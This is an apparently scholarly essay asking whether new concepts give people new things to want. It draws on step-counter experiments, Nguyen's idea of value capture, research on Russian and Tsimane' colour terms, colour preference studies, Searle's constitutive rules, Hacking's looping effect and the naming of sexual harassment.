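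The last two experiments are the most relevant to whether counting gives people something new to want. In the fifth, 236 adults read part of a book for eight minutes, some with a page counter, and then all read for two more minutes without one. In those two minutes, those who had previously had a counter read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the sixth, 66 students could choose after eight minutes whether to keep reading. Of those who had been able to check their page count, 27% chose to continue, compared with 48% of the rest. Etkin gives a p-value of 0.041 for this difference, but the percentages imply 9 of 33 students and 16 of 33, for which the standard test gives about 0.08.

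Etkin argues from these results that a counter doesn't give people the goal of doing as much as possible, since people with that goal would have kept reading. The first experiment also showed no sign that the counter had a bigger effect on people with a strong general desire to achieve.

The argument counts against a new desire to read more, but it doesn't rule out a new desire to see the number go up. Someone who wanted that would have no reason to continue once the counter was gone, just as a batter would have no reason to try for .300 in a game that nobody was scoring. The students who coloured more shapes with fewer crayons may have given up some of the fun to raise the number. They may also have guessed that the experimenter wanted a lot of shapes, since there was a counter on the screen. In either case, the effect seems to have ended when the counter disappeared, so any new want probably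 lasted only eight minutes and wasn't much like the herder's.

People who track themselves outside the laboratory usually choose to, and their choice may depend on what they already want. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) drew on surveys, field data and experiments with 8,101 people in all. They found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important and think they can control. So if people with step counters care more about walking than other people do, much of that difference may have existed before they bought the counters.

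### Value capture

A step counter worn for several years might have more effect than a counter shown on a screen for eight minutes. Nguyen describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. Both wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses they had never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

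He calls this value capture, and defines it by three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed, or is in the process of developing such values.
2. The agent is in a setting that supplies an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. That version, without any changes, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant part of life.

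Someone might start exercising to feel well and move easily. She buys a device that counts her daily steps, and at first she treats the count as a rough guide to whether she is exercising enough. Every few months, she asks herself whether she feels better, and if she doesn't, she tries something else. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture, because she is still acting on her original values. It becomes capture if she starts deciding what to do based on the step count and stops checking it against anything else.

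In value capture, a person takes over an outside version of a value as it stands. Learning a value from other people isn't enough. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, but he used her guidance to get started and then found out for himself what moved him. He thinks she would have been disappointed if he had gone on liking exactly what she liked. He also allows that people can choose value capture knowingly, as when they buy a Fitbit because they hope it will make them walk more.

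Nguyen objects to value capture because he thinks values work better when people adjust them to their own lives. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that people try out a goal and learn from how they feel whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb harder and harder routes on the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant routes and climbing them as delicately as he could, and came home from climbing trips happy. A standard measure is the same for everyone, so people can't adjust it in response to this kind of experience. Nguyen claims only that value capture has this drawback, not that it is always bad.

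In an interview about his January 2026 book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, Nguyen describes value capture in much the same way. A person with rich values encounters a simplified, typically quantified version of them, "and the simplified version takes over" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

Nguyen's 2024 article distinguishes two ways a measure can take over. In wholesale capture, people change what they say they value. Someone who went into a career for joy comes to care only about the money. In application capture, people describe their values as before, but use the measure to decide whether they are living up to them. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by how often others cite it, and write the next one accordingly.

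Only wholesale capture looks like a new final end. The academic still wants to do good work, and takes good work to consist in being cited. She has specified an end she already had, though in a particularly unfortunate way. If someone convinced her that her most cited article was her worst, she might be upset because she cares about the truth. So even when a measure dominates a person's decisions, she may not want a high score for its own sake.

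Value capture may add a want even if, as one might object, it also takes others away. John and Shelley seem to have had more to enjoy before they owned Fitbits, but a person can gain one want while losing several others or ceasing to act on them. A stronger objection is that value capture only narrows an old want. On this account, a walker who wanted to be fit, and thought of fitness as including many things, now pursues one of those things and has gained no new want.

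One could tell the difference by offering her a substitute. If she only has a narrower idea of fitness, she should be happy to cycle instead once someone persuades her that cycling is better exercise. If she wants steps, cycling won't give her what she wants. If she wants only a high count, she could get it by attaching the device to her dog. Most people would presumably consider that cheating, which suggests that they want to have taken the steps themselves. Some baseball players come closer to wanting just the number, since they are willing to sit on the bench to keep it.

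Plenty of people use measures without coming to care about them. They check their speed on the motorway or their weight at the doctor's and think no more about it. In another of Etkin's experiments, students could choose whether to look at their pedometers, and 29% never did. Nguyen doesn't deny this, since he says only that step counters invite capture. But it shows that having a measure isn't enough to make someone want a high score. A defender of the enabling view would naturally say that it also depends on what the person already wanted.

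### Whether anyone wants the number for itself

The most promising cases are people who keep pursuing a measure after it has stopped serving its original purpose for them. Nguyen mentions people who keep up their step counts even when it hurts their knees. He also says many people have told him that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness, then found years later that they had forgotten those goals and cared only about doing well on the device. If this is accurate, they have a new final end, like the herder who keeps his hundred sheep even though it means less milk.

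The word "forgotten" is a problem because someone who has lost sight of her reason for walking may give up the daily count as soon as a doctor reminds her of it. She would then be more like the rats that kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted and stopped only after they tasted it again. Nguyen's stories don't include what these people did after they noticed they had forgotten. People who noticed, agreed that the steps were doing them no good, and carried on anyway would be good evidence for the shaping view, but so far the evidence that such people exist is anecdotal.

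The batters, the students who retook the SAT and the law schools all pursued goals they couldn't have had without the measures, so these are cases of new wants. But they all had, or could easily have believed they had, something to gain from a better number, so the cases give little reason to think that the wants are final.

Marathon runners are harder to classify. Outside rewards explain very little of what they do, and the wish to impress other people may not explain the rest. But aiming for four hours could still be a means of running faster. In an interview with Milkman in *The Magic of Round Number Goals*, Pope says that people often use goals to impose psychological penalties and rewards on themselves. A runner who wants to run as fast as she can may know that she will slow down at 35 kilometres unless she has something definite to lose, so she tells herself that she must break four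 hours.

This explains why she chooses a target, and it fits the enabling view. It also explains why she might choose a round one, which is easier to remember and to care about than 3:57. But the target helps only if she comes to care about it. If she regarded it as a mere device for running faster, it would not keep her running at 35 kilometres, when she would much rather walk. At least until the race ends, she has to want to break four hours, not just to have the benefits of wanting it. Allen and colleagues cite a study by Alex Markle and others in which runners' satisfaction jumped at the point where they met their goal. The runners could be asked about this only after the race. A runner who finishes in 4:00:20 may well mind about the 20 seconds, although minding can no longer make her faster.

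## Colour concepts and what people pursue

Colour is a hard case for the claim that new concepts give people new things to want. Although a runner needs numbers to aim for a four-hour finish, people can pursue something red without colour words. Animals and infants tell colours apart, and can prefer some to others, without having names for them. If a creature with no concept of blue can already seek out blue things, it isn't obvious what the concept could add.

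In experiments published in 1914, the zoologist Karl von Frisch fed honeybees sugar water on a blue card that lay among grey cards of many shades. When he later put out clean cards with no food, the bees still gathered on the blue one. Brightness alone can't have guided them, because some of the greys would have looked about as bright as the blue. The bees were pursuing blue in a sense, but probably only as a sign of sugar water, and to do so they only needed to discriminate blue from grey.

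### Two Russian blues

Russian has no single word for all the shades English speakers call "blue", so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this habit affects how quickly people tell blues apart. They showed 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers, recruited around Boston, three blue squares at a time, one above the other two, and asked which of the lower squares exactly matched the top one. All three squares stayed on the screen until the person answered, so the task didn't rely on memory. Afterwards, each person sorted the 20 blues used in the test into lighter and darker ones, which showed where their own boundary lay.

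When the lower squares were similar shades, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the shades had different Russian names and 1,288 if they had the same name. This 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when people had to rehearse an eight-digit number during the task, but not when they had to remember a pattern of black squares. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, although they put the boundary between light and dark blue in almost the same place. Winawer and colleagues concluded that the Russian speakers were using language as they compared the squares, and that their eyes had not become permanently more sensitive. However, with no second task, Russian speakers made more mistakes on similar shades with different names (13%) than on those with the same name (7%). The researchers checked whether people had traded accuracy for speed and thought they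 had not.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, gave people the same task with many more trials for each pair of colours. They found no advantage for pairs with different names among 17 Russian speakers at the University of Aberdeen or 20 in Moscow. The Moscow group took about 567 milliseconds whether or not the names differed. The boundary between the two blues was also rather unstable. When darker shades came up more often, people in Moscow began to call some medium blues *goluboy*, but their boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move.

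Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage had nothing to do with words. In their Aberdeen experiment, people were slower to tell dark blues apart than light ones. If the same was true in Boston, dark pairs would have raised the average time for shades with the same name, especially among the Russian speakers, who were slower overall. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for why rehearsing a number removed the advantage, and they didn't repeat that part of the study. They also couldn't display five of the original 20 blues, and all the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had grown up with a second language. So the 2007 finding is in doubt but not refuted. The Aberdeen Russians did switch more sharply from one name to the other than the comparison group switched from "dark blue" to "light blue", which fits the original idea.

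Evidence for an influence of language also comes from languages other than Russian. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when one colour was green and the other blue than when both were green or both were blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better when the two colours had different Berinmo names. Names may simply give people a second way of remembering what they saw.

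A computer model shows how names could have such an effect. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) compared artificial neural networks that had the Russian words for blue with networks that had the English ones. Different shades of blue produced more dissimilar activity in the Russian networks, with an average dissimilarity score of 11.93, against 7.92 in the English networks. For shades of green, where the two languages don't differ in this way, the scores were almost identical (7.08 and 7.05). This makes it credible that words can make a learning system respond more differently to two shades, but it doesn't establish whether they do so in people.

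Even if the original result is right and Russian speakers are a tenth of a second quicker to tell the two blues apart, that speed gives them no new goal. English speakers can see the difference too. An Englishwoman can love navy and dislike sky blue, paint her door navy, and take the tin back if the shop gives her the wrong one.

### Learning to separate blue from green

The Tsimane' have two common words for green and blue, *shandyes* and *yushñus*, but people who speak only Tsimane' use either word for the whole range. Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact*, studied what happens when Tsimane' speakers learn Spanish, which separates green from blue. They asked 71 people who spoke only Tsimane', 30 who spoke both languages and 30 who spoke only Spanish to name 84 coloured chips. (The article gives a total of 152 participants,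 but these groups add up to 131.)

When they spoke Tsimane', the bilinguals gave their own words narrower meanings instead of borrowing the Spanish ones. Most of them agreed on *shandyes* for some of the green chips and *yushñus* for some of the blue ones. The people who spoke only Tsimane' had no majority name for any green or blue chip.

The researchers also measured how well each group's words would help a listener guess which chip a speaker had in mind. The score for a chip c is

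S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log(1 / P(c | w))

where the sum runs over all the words w that people might use. P(w | c) is the probability that a speaker calls the chip w, and P(c | w) is the probability that someone who says w means that chip. A lower score is better. The average was 5.16 for people who spoke only Tsimane', 4.42 for bilinguals speaking Tsimane' and 3.70 for people who spoke only Spanish. If the logarithm is to base 2, hearing a word left a listener with the equivalent of about 36 equally likely chips in the first group, 21 in the second and 13 in the third.

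This is better evidence of a change in concepts than a difference in reaction times would be, because it concerns how people group colours. But learning Spanish may not fully explain it. The bilinguals who filled in a questionnaire had lived in mainly Spanish-speaking communities for more than eight years on average, so they may also have handled more dyed cloth and coloured plastic.

None of the tasks measured what anyone wanted. The bilinguals would be a good group to measure this in, because people presumably learn Spanish to trade, study or find work, not to get better at colours. One could offer shirts or beads in various blues and greens to the bilinguals and to their neighbours who speak only Tsimane', and see whether the bilinguals care more about getting one colour rather than the other. If they did, one would still need to check that they hadn't just picked up Bolivian fashions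 along with the language.

### Why people like some colours

People with few colour words still have favourite colours. The Himba of rural Namibia speak a language with five colour terms, according to *Language and Color Perception*. In 2013, Taylor, Clifford and Franklin compared Himba adults' colour preferences with those of British adults. *Interior Color and Psychological Functioning in a University Residence Hall* reports that the two groups' preferences differed in ways that existing theories couldn't explain.

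This may not be due to vocabulary, because the Himba and the British also differ in what they own, wear, eat and see around them. *Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology*, a study of the Yali of Papua, also suggests that seeing the colours on a computer screen may have biased the Himba towards more saturated ones.

The leading theory of colour preference, which Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss proposed in 2010, is that people like a colour to the extent that they like the things they associate with it. Someone who enjoys clear skies and clean water will tend to like blue, and someone disgusted by rotting food may dislike certain browns. Words play little part in this theory. To test it, Palmer and Schloss averaged how much people liked the things they associated with each colour, giving more weight to things that matched the colour closely.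 *A test of the ecological valence theory of color preference* (Al-Rasheed, Franklin and Maule, 2022) reports that this average explained up to 80% of the variation in American adults' colour preferences.

People may like some things because of their colours, which could partly explain the correlation. An American study of autumn leaves helps with this problem, because leaves turn red whether or not anyone likes red. Schloss and Heck (2017), in *Seasonal Changes in Color Preferences Are Linked to Variations in Environmental Colors*, had people rate the same colours nine times over 11 weeks of autumn. Their liking for the colours of the local leaves rose, peaked at about the time the leaves were most colourful, and fell as winter approached. Their liking for other colours didn't change significantly. How much a person's ratings changed depended on how much they liked autumn things.

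These people had presumably known the colours for years, so a new concept can't explain why they liked these colours more in autumn. Their extra liking for red and orange declined towards winter, which suggests that it depended on the leaves and didn't become a taste for the colours themselves.

Colours can also acquire value from social groups. *Universality and superiority in preference for chromatic composition of art paintings* cites research that traces students' colour preferences to their feelings about university colours. Pink is another likely example. According to *Cultural Components of Sex Differences in Color Preference* (2021), boys and girls between 3 and 24 months old show no difference in the colours they prefer, but girls' liking for pink grows between the ages of two and five. This is probably because girls learn which things other people consider suitable for girls. Children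 also learn many colour words at this age, but learning the word "pink" is a weaker explanation because boys learn it too. Girls may need some category of pink to apply what they have learned from others to a bicycle they have never seen, but the category isn't what makes the bicycle attractive.

Liking a colour on a test card also differs from wanting things in that colour. Jonauskaite, Mohr and colleagues (2016), in *Most and Least Preferred Colours Differ According to Object Context*, asked 88 people to choose their favourite colours in general, for the walls of a room and for a T-shirt. Their choices varied widely between contexts. Someone whose favourite colour is scarlet may want a scarlet shirt or car but hate the idea of a scarlet bedroom. She could want the shirt or car after seeing one, even if she had no word for the colour.

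### When a name changes a choice

Shops sell paint, lipstick and sweets under names that barely describe a colour. In *Shades of Meaning*, Miller and Kahn (2005) tested whether such names affect what people choose. As thanks for taking part in another experiment, 100 students could help themselves to jelly beans from six cups. Half saw ordinary labels such as "cherry red" and "blueberry blue", and half saw vague ones such as "Florida red" and "moody blue". Students took an average of 7.8 jelly beans with the ordinary names and 18.0 with the vague ones. When a research assistant distracted them with questions as they chose, they took about six with either kind of name.

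Miller and Kahn suggest that people expect to learn something useful from a label. When they don't, they try to work out why the seller chose it, and usually think of something good about the product. This takes some thought, which would explain why the names had no effect on students who were busy answering questions.

In the main experiment, 143 students imagined ordering a sweater from a catalogue. Some saw the colour names before the colours, and others saw the colours first. They then rated, on an 11-point scale, how satisfied they were with the sweater they had chosen. With vague names such as "friendly green", average satisfaction was 5.6 for students who saw the names first and 3.9 for those who saw the colours first. With unusual but descriptive names such as "Kermit green", the order had the opposite effect: satisfaction was 4.4 with the names first and 6.6 with the colours first.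 Miller and Kahn suggest that students who could already see the colour enjoyed working out why it was called Kermit green.

Jeanine Skorinko and colleagues reported in 2006 that people liked the same colour better when it was called "mocha" rather than "brown".

These results show that a name can change what people choose, but they are weak evidence that a colour *concept* does. "Moody blue" doesn't distinguish one shade of blue from another, so reading it on a jar wouldn't help anyone sort blue jelly beans by shade. If Miller and Kahn are right, the students took more because they expected the sweets to be nicer, and they already wanted nice sweets. "Mocha" does pick out a kind of brown, but people also associate it with coffee and chocolate, which may be why it appeals to them.

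The experiments also don't show that the effect lasts, because the students chose only once and the sweater was imaginary. Kahn told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a customer may try a product because of a gimmicky name but won't buy it again if it disappoints.

### Whether wants come first

People who have a precise word for a colour may care about it more than others do, but perhaps only because people invent words for what they already care about. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) make a similar argument about whole languages in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*. They used a survey of 110 languages to calculate how well speakers could identify colours to each other by name. Languages differed greatly, but names generally worked better for warm colours, such as red and yellow, than for cool ones, such as blue and green.

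Their explanation starts with where the colours occur. In a large collection of photographs, the objects people picked out as noticeable tended to be warm, while the backgrounds tended to be cool. Sky, water and leaves are usually behind the things people talk about. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2017) that warm colours belong to "all the stuff that we interact with and want to talk about".

Colour words are especially useful for telling apart things that are otherwise the same. Somebody who wants one of two plastic cups that differ only in colour has to ask for the red one, but can ask for a banana without mentioning its colour. This may be why the Tsimane' rarely mentioned colour when describing familiar objects, and why they named colours more readily on artificially coloured things than on natural ones. Gibson and colleagues conclude that industrial goods make colour words more useful.

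Perception may also help explain why languages describe warm colours better. *Do we feel colours?*, a 2025 review, notes that people can detect smaller physical differences between warm colours than between cool ones, so perhaps warm colours have more names because people see more variety in them. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* likewise looks for the origin of the main division between colours in the eye's cone cells. But perception can't easily explain why the Tsimane' name colours more readily on manufactured things than on natural ones, since they presumably see red the same way on both. Most likely, perception makes some distinctions easy and people's interests determine which of these are worth naming.

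Gibson and colleagues' evidence shows that practical interests shape colour vocabularies, but desires are only some of those interests. People can want to talk about something without wanting to have it. They need a word for the colour of a poisonous berry as much as for the colour of an edible one.

Their argument also concerns how languages develop over generations. A child who learns "orange" didn't invent the word and probably didn't ask for it. Learning it could give her a new want even if her ancestors needed it to discuss things they already wanted. But the argument does undermine comparisons between peoples as evidence that colour words create wants. If people with more colour words turned out to want more coloured things, having more coloured things to choose from might explain both.

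### Wanting a colour as such

None of these studies shows that learning a colour concept gives anyone a lasting new want. The experiments on blues measured speed, the Tsimane' study measured naming, and the research on preference compared colours that people already knew. To show this, researchers would have to teach some people a new colour category, give others equal time with the same colours, and check months later whether only the first group made an effort to get things in that colour.

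A colour concept makes new goals possible. A woman who collects turquoise things, for example, might own a teapot, a stamp and a bus ticket that have nothing else in common. She could do some of this collecting without the concept, since even an animal trained on one blue object may approach another. But the animal can do this only with objects in front of it. With the concept, she can plan a turquoise shelf before she owns anything to put on it, decide that a rather green vase doesn't count, and ask a friend to look out for turquoise things in Portugal. The friend doesn't have to share her taste or have seen the shelf, as long as he knows what turquoise is.

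Someone who wants a chair to match her curtains can hold a scrap of the curtain against it, much as the Pirahã could put a balloon next to each spool of thread. She needs the scrap but no name for the colour. With a manufacturer's colour code, she can order the paint by telephone and complain if the shade is wrong. She already wanted the chair to match, so the code only gives her a new way to do it.

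The collector's desire looks more like a new final end, because an object's being turquoise serves no other purpose for her. But her case doesn't show that the concept produced the desire. Her desire may have begun with love for her grandmother's turquoise brooch, as Palmer and Schloss's theory would suggest. Most people who know the word "turquoise" don't collect turquoise things.

Sometimes names create the goal. Miller and Kahn mention that Crayola was selling crayons in 120 colours by 2005, including "razzmatazz" and "fuzzy wuzzy brown". A child can want the complete set only because somebody has divided the colours into 120 and named each one. Suppose she discovers that two crayons with different names are exactly the same colour. She would need only one of them to have every colour, but both to have every Crayola crayon.

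## Social concepts that create things to want

Social concepts seem more likely than other concepts to give people new things to want. Games, governments and laws create far more goals than new crayon colours do. For example, there were no checkmates before people played chess and no office to win before they held elections.

### Goals that exist only under rules

In 1955, the philosopher John Rawls pointed out that some actions depend on the rules of a practice. A person can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood without a game, but can steal a base or strike out only in a game of baseball.

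John Searle built a theory of society on this idea. In 1969, he contrasted rules that regulate something people could do anyway, such as driving, with constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. *Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, a certain position of the pieces counts as checkmate. In the United States, a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill. These rules can build on each other. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and making certain promises counts as entering into a contract.

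Searle argues that a dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown. One could train the dog to bark whenever a man with a ball crosses a line, and presumably to want this to happen, if food always followed. But the dog would be just as pleased by a man crossing a line on a beach. To think of a touchdown, Searle argues, one has to represent the crossing as something more, and this takes language or at least symbols, since nothing in the physical scene marks the difference. He adds that we know too little about other primates to rule out that some of them can do this.

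Social concepts are the clearest case so far of concepts making new goals possible. Before the herder could count, he could already aim at a hundred sheep by filling the hundred stalls in his barn, so counting only gave him a new way to describe that goal. But until chess had rules, there were no checkmates to aim at under any description. This argument needs no experiment, because it depends only on what a checkmate is.

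The practice of chess makes checkmate possible, but a player needs the concept of checkmate to want it. Suppose a four-year-old is pushing pieces around a board with her grandfather and traps his king by chance. He groans and tips it over, which delights her. She may have checkmated him, but she wanted only the groan. If he groans just as loudly at an illegal move, she will be just as happy to repeat that. Her older brother, who knows what checkmate is, would complain that their grandfather was only pretending to have lost.

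A person can also have the concept of a practice that doesn't exist where they live. A woman who lives under an absolute king but has read about elections can want to vote. She needs the concept of voting to want this, but she can't vote until there are elections. Similarly, many same-sex couples wanted to marry before any law allowed it, and the law changed partly because they wanted to. Thomasson notes in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* that many places have dropped the rule that a marriage joins one man and one woman, while keeping the connections between marriage and thousands of legal rights.

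### The wish to win

A beginner can learn what checkmate is without caring about it. Most do care, because they want to win, but it isn't obvious that they got this desire from chess.

Lorini (2014), in *Meta-institutional Concepts*, argues that the rules of chess specify how to win, by checkmating the opponent's king, but don't create the concept of winning. Football and tennis have different conditions for winning, yet "winning" means the same in all three games. Lorini's argument concerns concepts, but something similar seems true of desires. A child who has raced her brother to the gate already knows what it is to want to win. When she learns chess, checkmate becomes one more way of winning, so her new desire to checkmate her opponent is a more specific form of her old desire to win.

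Lorini takes an example from the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer, who imagined a country called Ruritania where priests move chess pieces once a year, following all the usual rules, to learn the will of the gods. If White mates Black, the crops will flourish, and if Black mates White, there will be trouble. The Ruritanians have no competitive games. When a visitor suggests a game of chess to his host, the host is appalled, and he is even more shocked when the visitor asks whether White should always win. Lorini concludes that the Ruritanians don't play chess, although Wittgenstein thought we would say that a similar tribe did. Either way, the Ruritanians presumably hope White will win because they want enough food.

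Lorini also mentions a real example in a footnote. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1962 that the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea had learned football, but would play for several days, until each side had won and lost equally often. They must have understood what a win was to keep the sides level. One brief second-hand report is not much evidence, but it suggests that people can adopt the rules of a competitive game without also adopting the desire to finish ahead.

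All this fits the enabling view. The rules supply a new possible goal, and what people do with it depends on what else they want. The view is harder to apply to the chess player who passes up a quick win for a more beautiful one, or to the composer of chess problems who arranges positions that will never come up in a game, because they care about something in chess besides winning. One could reply that they already liked elegance and now look for it in chess too, though it would be difficult to say what this elegance is without mentioning chess.

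### Obligations

Institutions also create rights and duties. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first, the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. It gradually crumbles until only a line of stones is left, but the stones still keep people out, now only because people accept the line as a boundary that they mustn't cross.

A sheep will step over the stones, though the wall would have stopped it. But a herder who accepts the boundary has a reason to stay on his own side, even if the grass is better on the other. Searle calls this a desire-independent reason, because it applies whether or not the herder feels like respecting the boundary. Promises and debts provide reasons of the same kind.

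If such reasons can move people by themselves, they are a serious problem for the view that new wants always depend on old ones. The herder would come to want to stay on his side because he understands what a boundary is, not because staying there gets him anything he wanted before. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle asks how a reason that doesn't depend on desire can have any effect if every voluntary action expresses a desire to perform it. He answers in other work that recognising an obligation can produce the desire to fulfil it.

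This argument explains how obligations work but doesn't show why people honour them. A defender of the enabling view will say that the herder wants to avoid a quarrel, or wants his neighbours to respect his own boundary in return. We could test this by seeing whether he keeps to his side on a foggy night when nobody would find out. If he does, he may still be acting on a general wish to do what is right, which he had before anyone laid out these stones. But he must have acquired that wish somehow, and it is hard to imagine him having it without any concept of what people owe each other.

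### Kinds of people

Some social concepts apply to the people who learn them. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifying people changes them. These changes may make experts' beliefs about them false, and the experts then revise the classification. He called this the looping effect.

Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, begins with carvings at Persepolis that show 23 of the peoples ruled by the Persian king Xerxes, each bringing its typical tribute. According to a guidebook, which Hacking quotes with some irony, the craftsmen of each country tried to bring finer things every year. If so, they would have been changing what was typical of their people. Hacking also suggests that some of these peoples didn't exist *as* peoples until the empire had classified, organised and taxed them. A farmer in Bactria could want lower taxes without any such classification, but he couldn't want the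 Bactrians to be free until he thought of himself and others as Bactrians. Hacking offers this as a model of what may have happened, not as history.

His best-known case, multiple personality, is much more recent. *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006) describes how it spread in North America. Around 1970, a few sensational cases came to light, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms their doctors expected, and later stranger ones. The first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists had come to regard a large number as normal and tried to draw out more. They also decided that the cause was forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then recovered memories of abuse.

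By then the concept had the support of clinics, an international society with annual meetings, weekend training courses for therapists, and television talk shows that taught the public what a "multiple" was like. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to a split-personality bar. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to arrive with a full set of separate characters, and patients stopped doing so.

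Hacking distinguishes two claims about multiple personality. The first is that nobody had multiple personalities in 1955 and many people did in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think doctors in 1955 had overlooked such people, and sceptics reject it because they think there weren't any in 1985 either. Hacking accepts it, but he cares more about the second claim, that being a multiple was not a way to live and experience oneself in 1955 but was by 1985. He thinks both sides can accept this. In the terms used here, the second claim is that the category created a new possible goal.

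Whether it also created new wants is less clear. The patients were unhappy and presumably wanted help, and the diagnosis gave them an explanation and a therapist. The bar is better evidence of a new want, since people don't go to bars for treatment. Some of its customers may have wanted to live openly as multiples, which nobody could have wanted in 1955. But they may just have wanted company that wouldn't find them odd. Hacking doesn't report asking them, and his account rests on his own reading and observation, with no comparison group. If he is right about the later change in symptoms, it suggests that most patients had not come to value having many personalities for its own sake. But symptoms are different from goals, and it would be unfair to assume that the patients chose their symptoms.

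The other possible explanations give the concept a smaller role. In *Laying Out the Moods*, a London Review of Books piece about Hacking's work, the sociologist Sherry Turkle asks whether committed therapists were manipulating suggestible patients, or whether multiple personality was a new symptom of an old disease. If therapists produced it, the patients may mainly have wanted to please them. If it was an old disease, the concept may have changed only how people expressed their distress. Hacking also mentions the view that treatments change people but ideas don't.

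Metapsychology's review of *Historical Ontology*, a collection of Hacking's essays, criticises his use of Anscombe's idea that people act intentionally only under certain descriptions. According to the reviewer, Anscombe meant to show that a man who greets a friend by waving, and so moves his body, is performing one action under three descriptions, not three actions. On that reading, a new description needn't create a new action, which seems right. But in Anscombe's plank example, a man can't intentionally saw Smith's plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Similarly, nobody could set out to live as a multiple without some idea of what a multiple was. Hacking's argument therefore still supports the claim that a new description can create a new possible goal, though it can't by itself support anything stronger.

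High-functioning autism may be a better example of a category that led to a new want. Hacking is sure that such people existed in 1950, but they couldn't yet think of themselves in that way. By 2006, some of them were talking about an autism liberation front and telling others to stop trying to make them "normal". A man in 1950 could have wished that people would stop correcting him, but he would have needed the category to want them to accept autistic people as they are, which is a different and wider aim. This aim still seems to grow out of the older wish, since those who have it are mostly people whom others have tried to correct.

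### The naming of sexual harassment

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a category that the people affected made for themselves. Her example is the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She began using the stairs to avoid him, asked for a transfer but didn't get one, and finally left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted way to describe why she had left, so she gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Wood then met other women who had been through similar things. In 1975, while planning a public meeting, a group of them looked for a name for what had happened and settled on "sexual harassment".

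Fricker calls Wood's situation a hermeneutical injustice. Someone suffers this injustice when her society lacks the concepts she needs to understand an important part of her own experience or explain it to others, and lacks them because people like her have had too little influence on its shared concepts. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did not harm him and, if anything, protected him.

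Wood took the stairs, asked for a transfer and resigned, so she clearly wanted the professor to leave her alone before anyone had a name for what he was doing. The concept of sexual harassment didn't give her that want, but it made other goals possible, such as a workplace rule against it, or a complaint that an official would recognise as a good reason to leave a job. People went on to pursue those goals. Thomasson says the terms "sexual harassment" and "hostile environment" were the key to getting people to identify the behaviour, see it as a problem, and treat it as something the law could prohibit.

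"The key" may slightly overstate it. Paulette Barnes, a payroll clerk who said she had lost her job at the US Environmental Protection Agency for refusing her supervisor's advances, had already sued for sex discrimination. She lost in 1974, the year before the Cornell group chose its term, and won on appeal in 1977. So a woman could demand a legal remedy using an older concept. But "sex discrimination" was an awkward fit, and the first court held that the supervisor had objected to her refusal, not her sex. The new concept made it easier to demand a remedy, and to see that what had happened to Barnes in Washington had also happened to a university employee in Ithaca.

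Some philosophers doubt that women like Wood failed to understand their own experience. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that marginalized people often have ways of understanding what happens to them, even if the people in power have no words for it. Gaile Pohlhaus argued the following year that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others have already developed. On this view, the women at Cornell may have had a working concept before they had a term for it, but lacked people who would listen.

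If this is right, the name mostly gave the women a new means of getting what they already wanted. But their wants may also have widened in scope. A woman who thinks she has had the bad luck to work for an unpleasant man wants to get away from him. Once she sees what he does as an instance of something that happens in offices everywhere, she can want it to stop everywhere, including in places where she will never work. This would be a new want, and it would no longer serve only her own comfort. However, she may have cared about other women all along and learned only that they had the same problem.

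Unlike the example of the child at the chessboard, this case has historical support. There was a time before the name, and laws and policies came after it. But the women found the name while meeting, comparing experiences and organising a campaign. Any of these activities could have changed what they wanted, and the historical record has no comparison group that did all of them without finding a name.

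### New kinds of good

The women at Cornell wanted other people to recognise a wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, discusses moral pioneers, people who think of new ways to be good. He complains that discussions of how to do good usually treat it as choosing from a list of known options, such as recommended charities, when somebody has to think of those options first. In his view, people before the Gospels could not imagine turning the other cheek as a response to injury, so they had never considered and rejected it.

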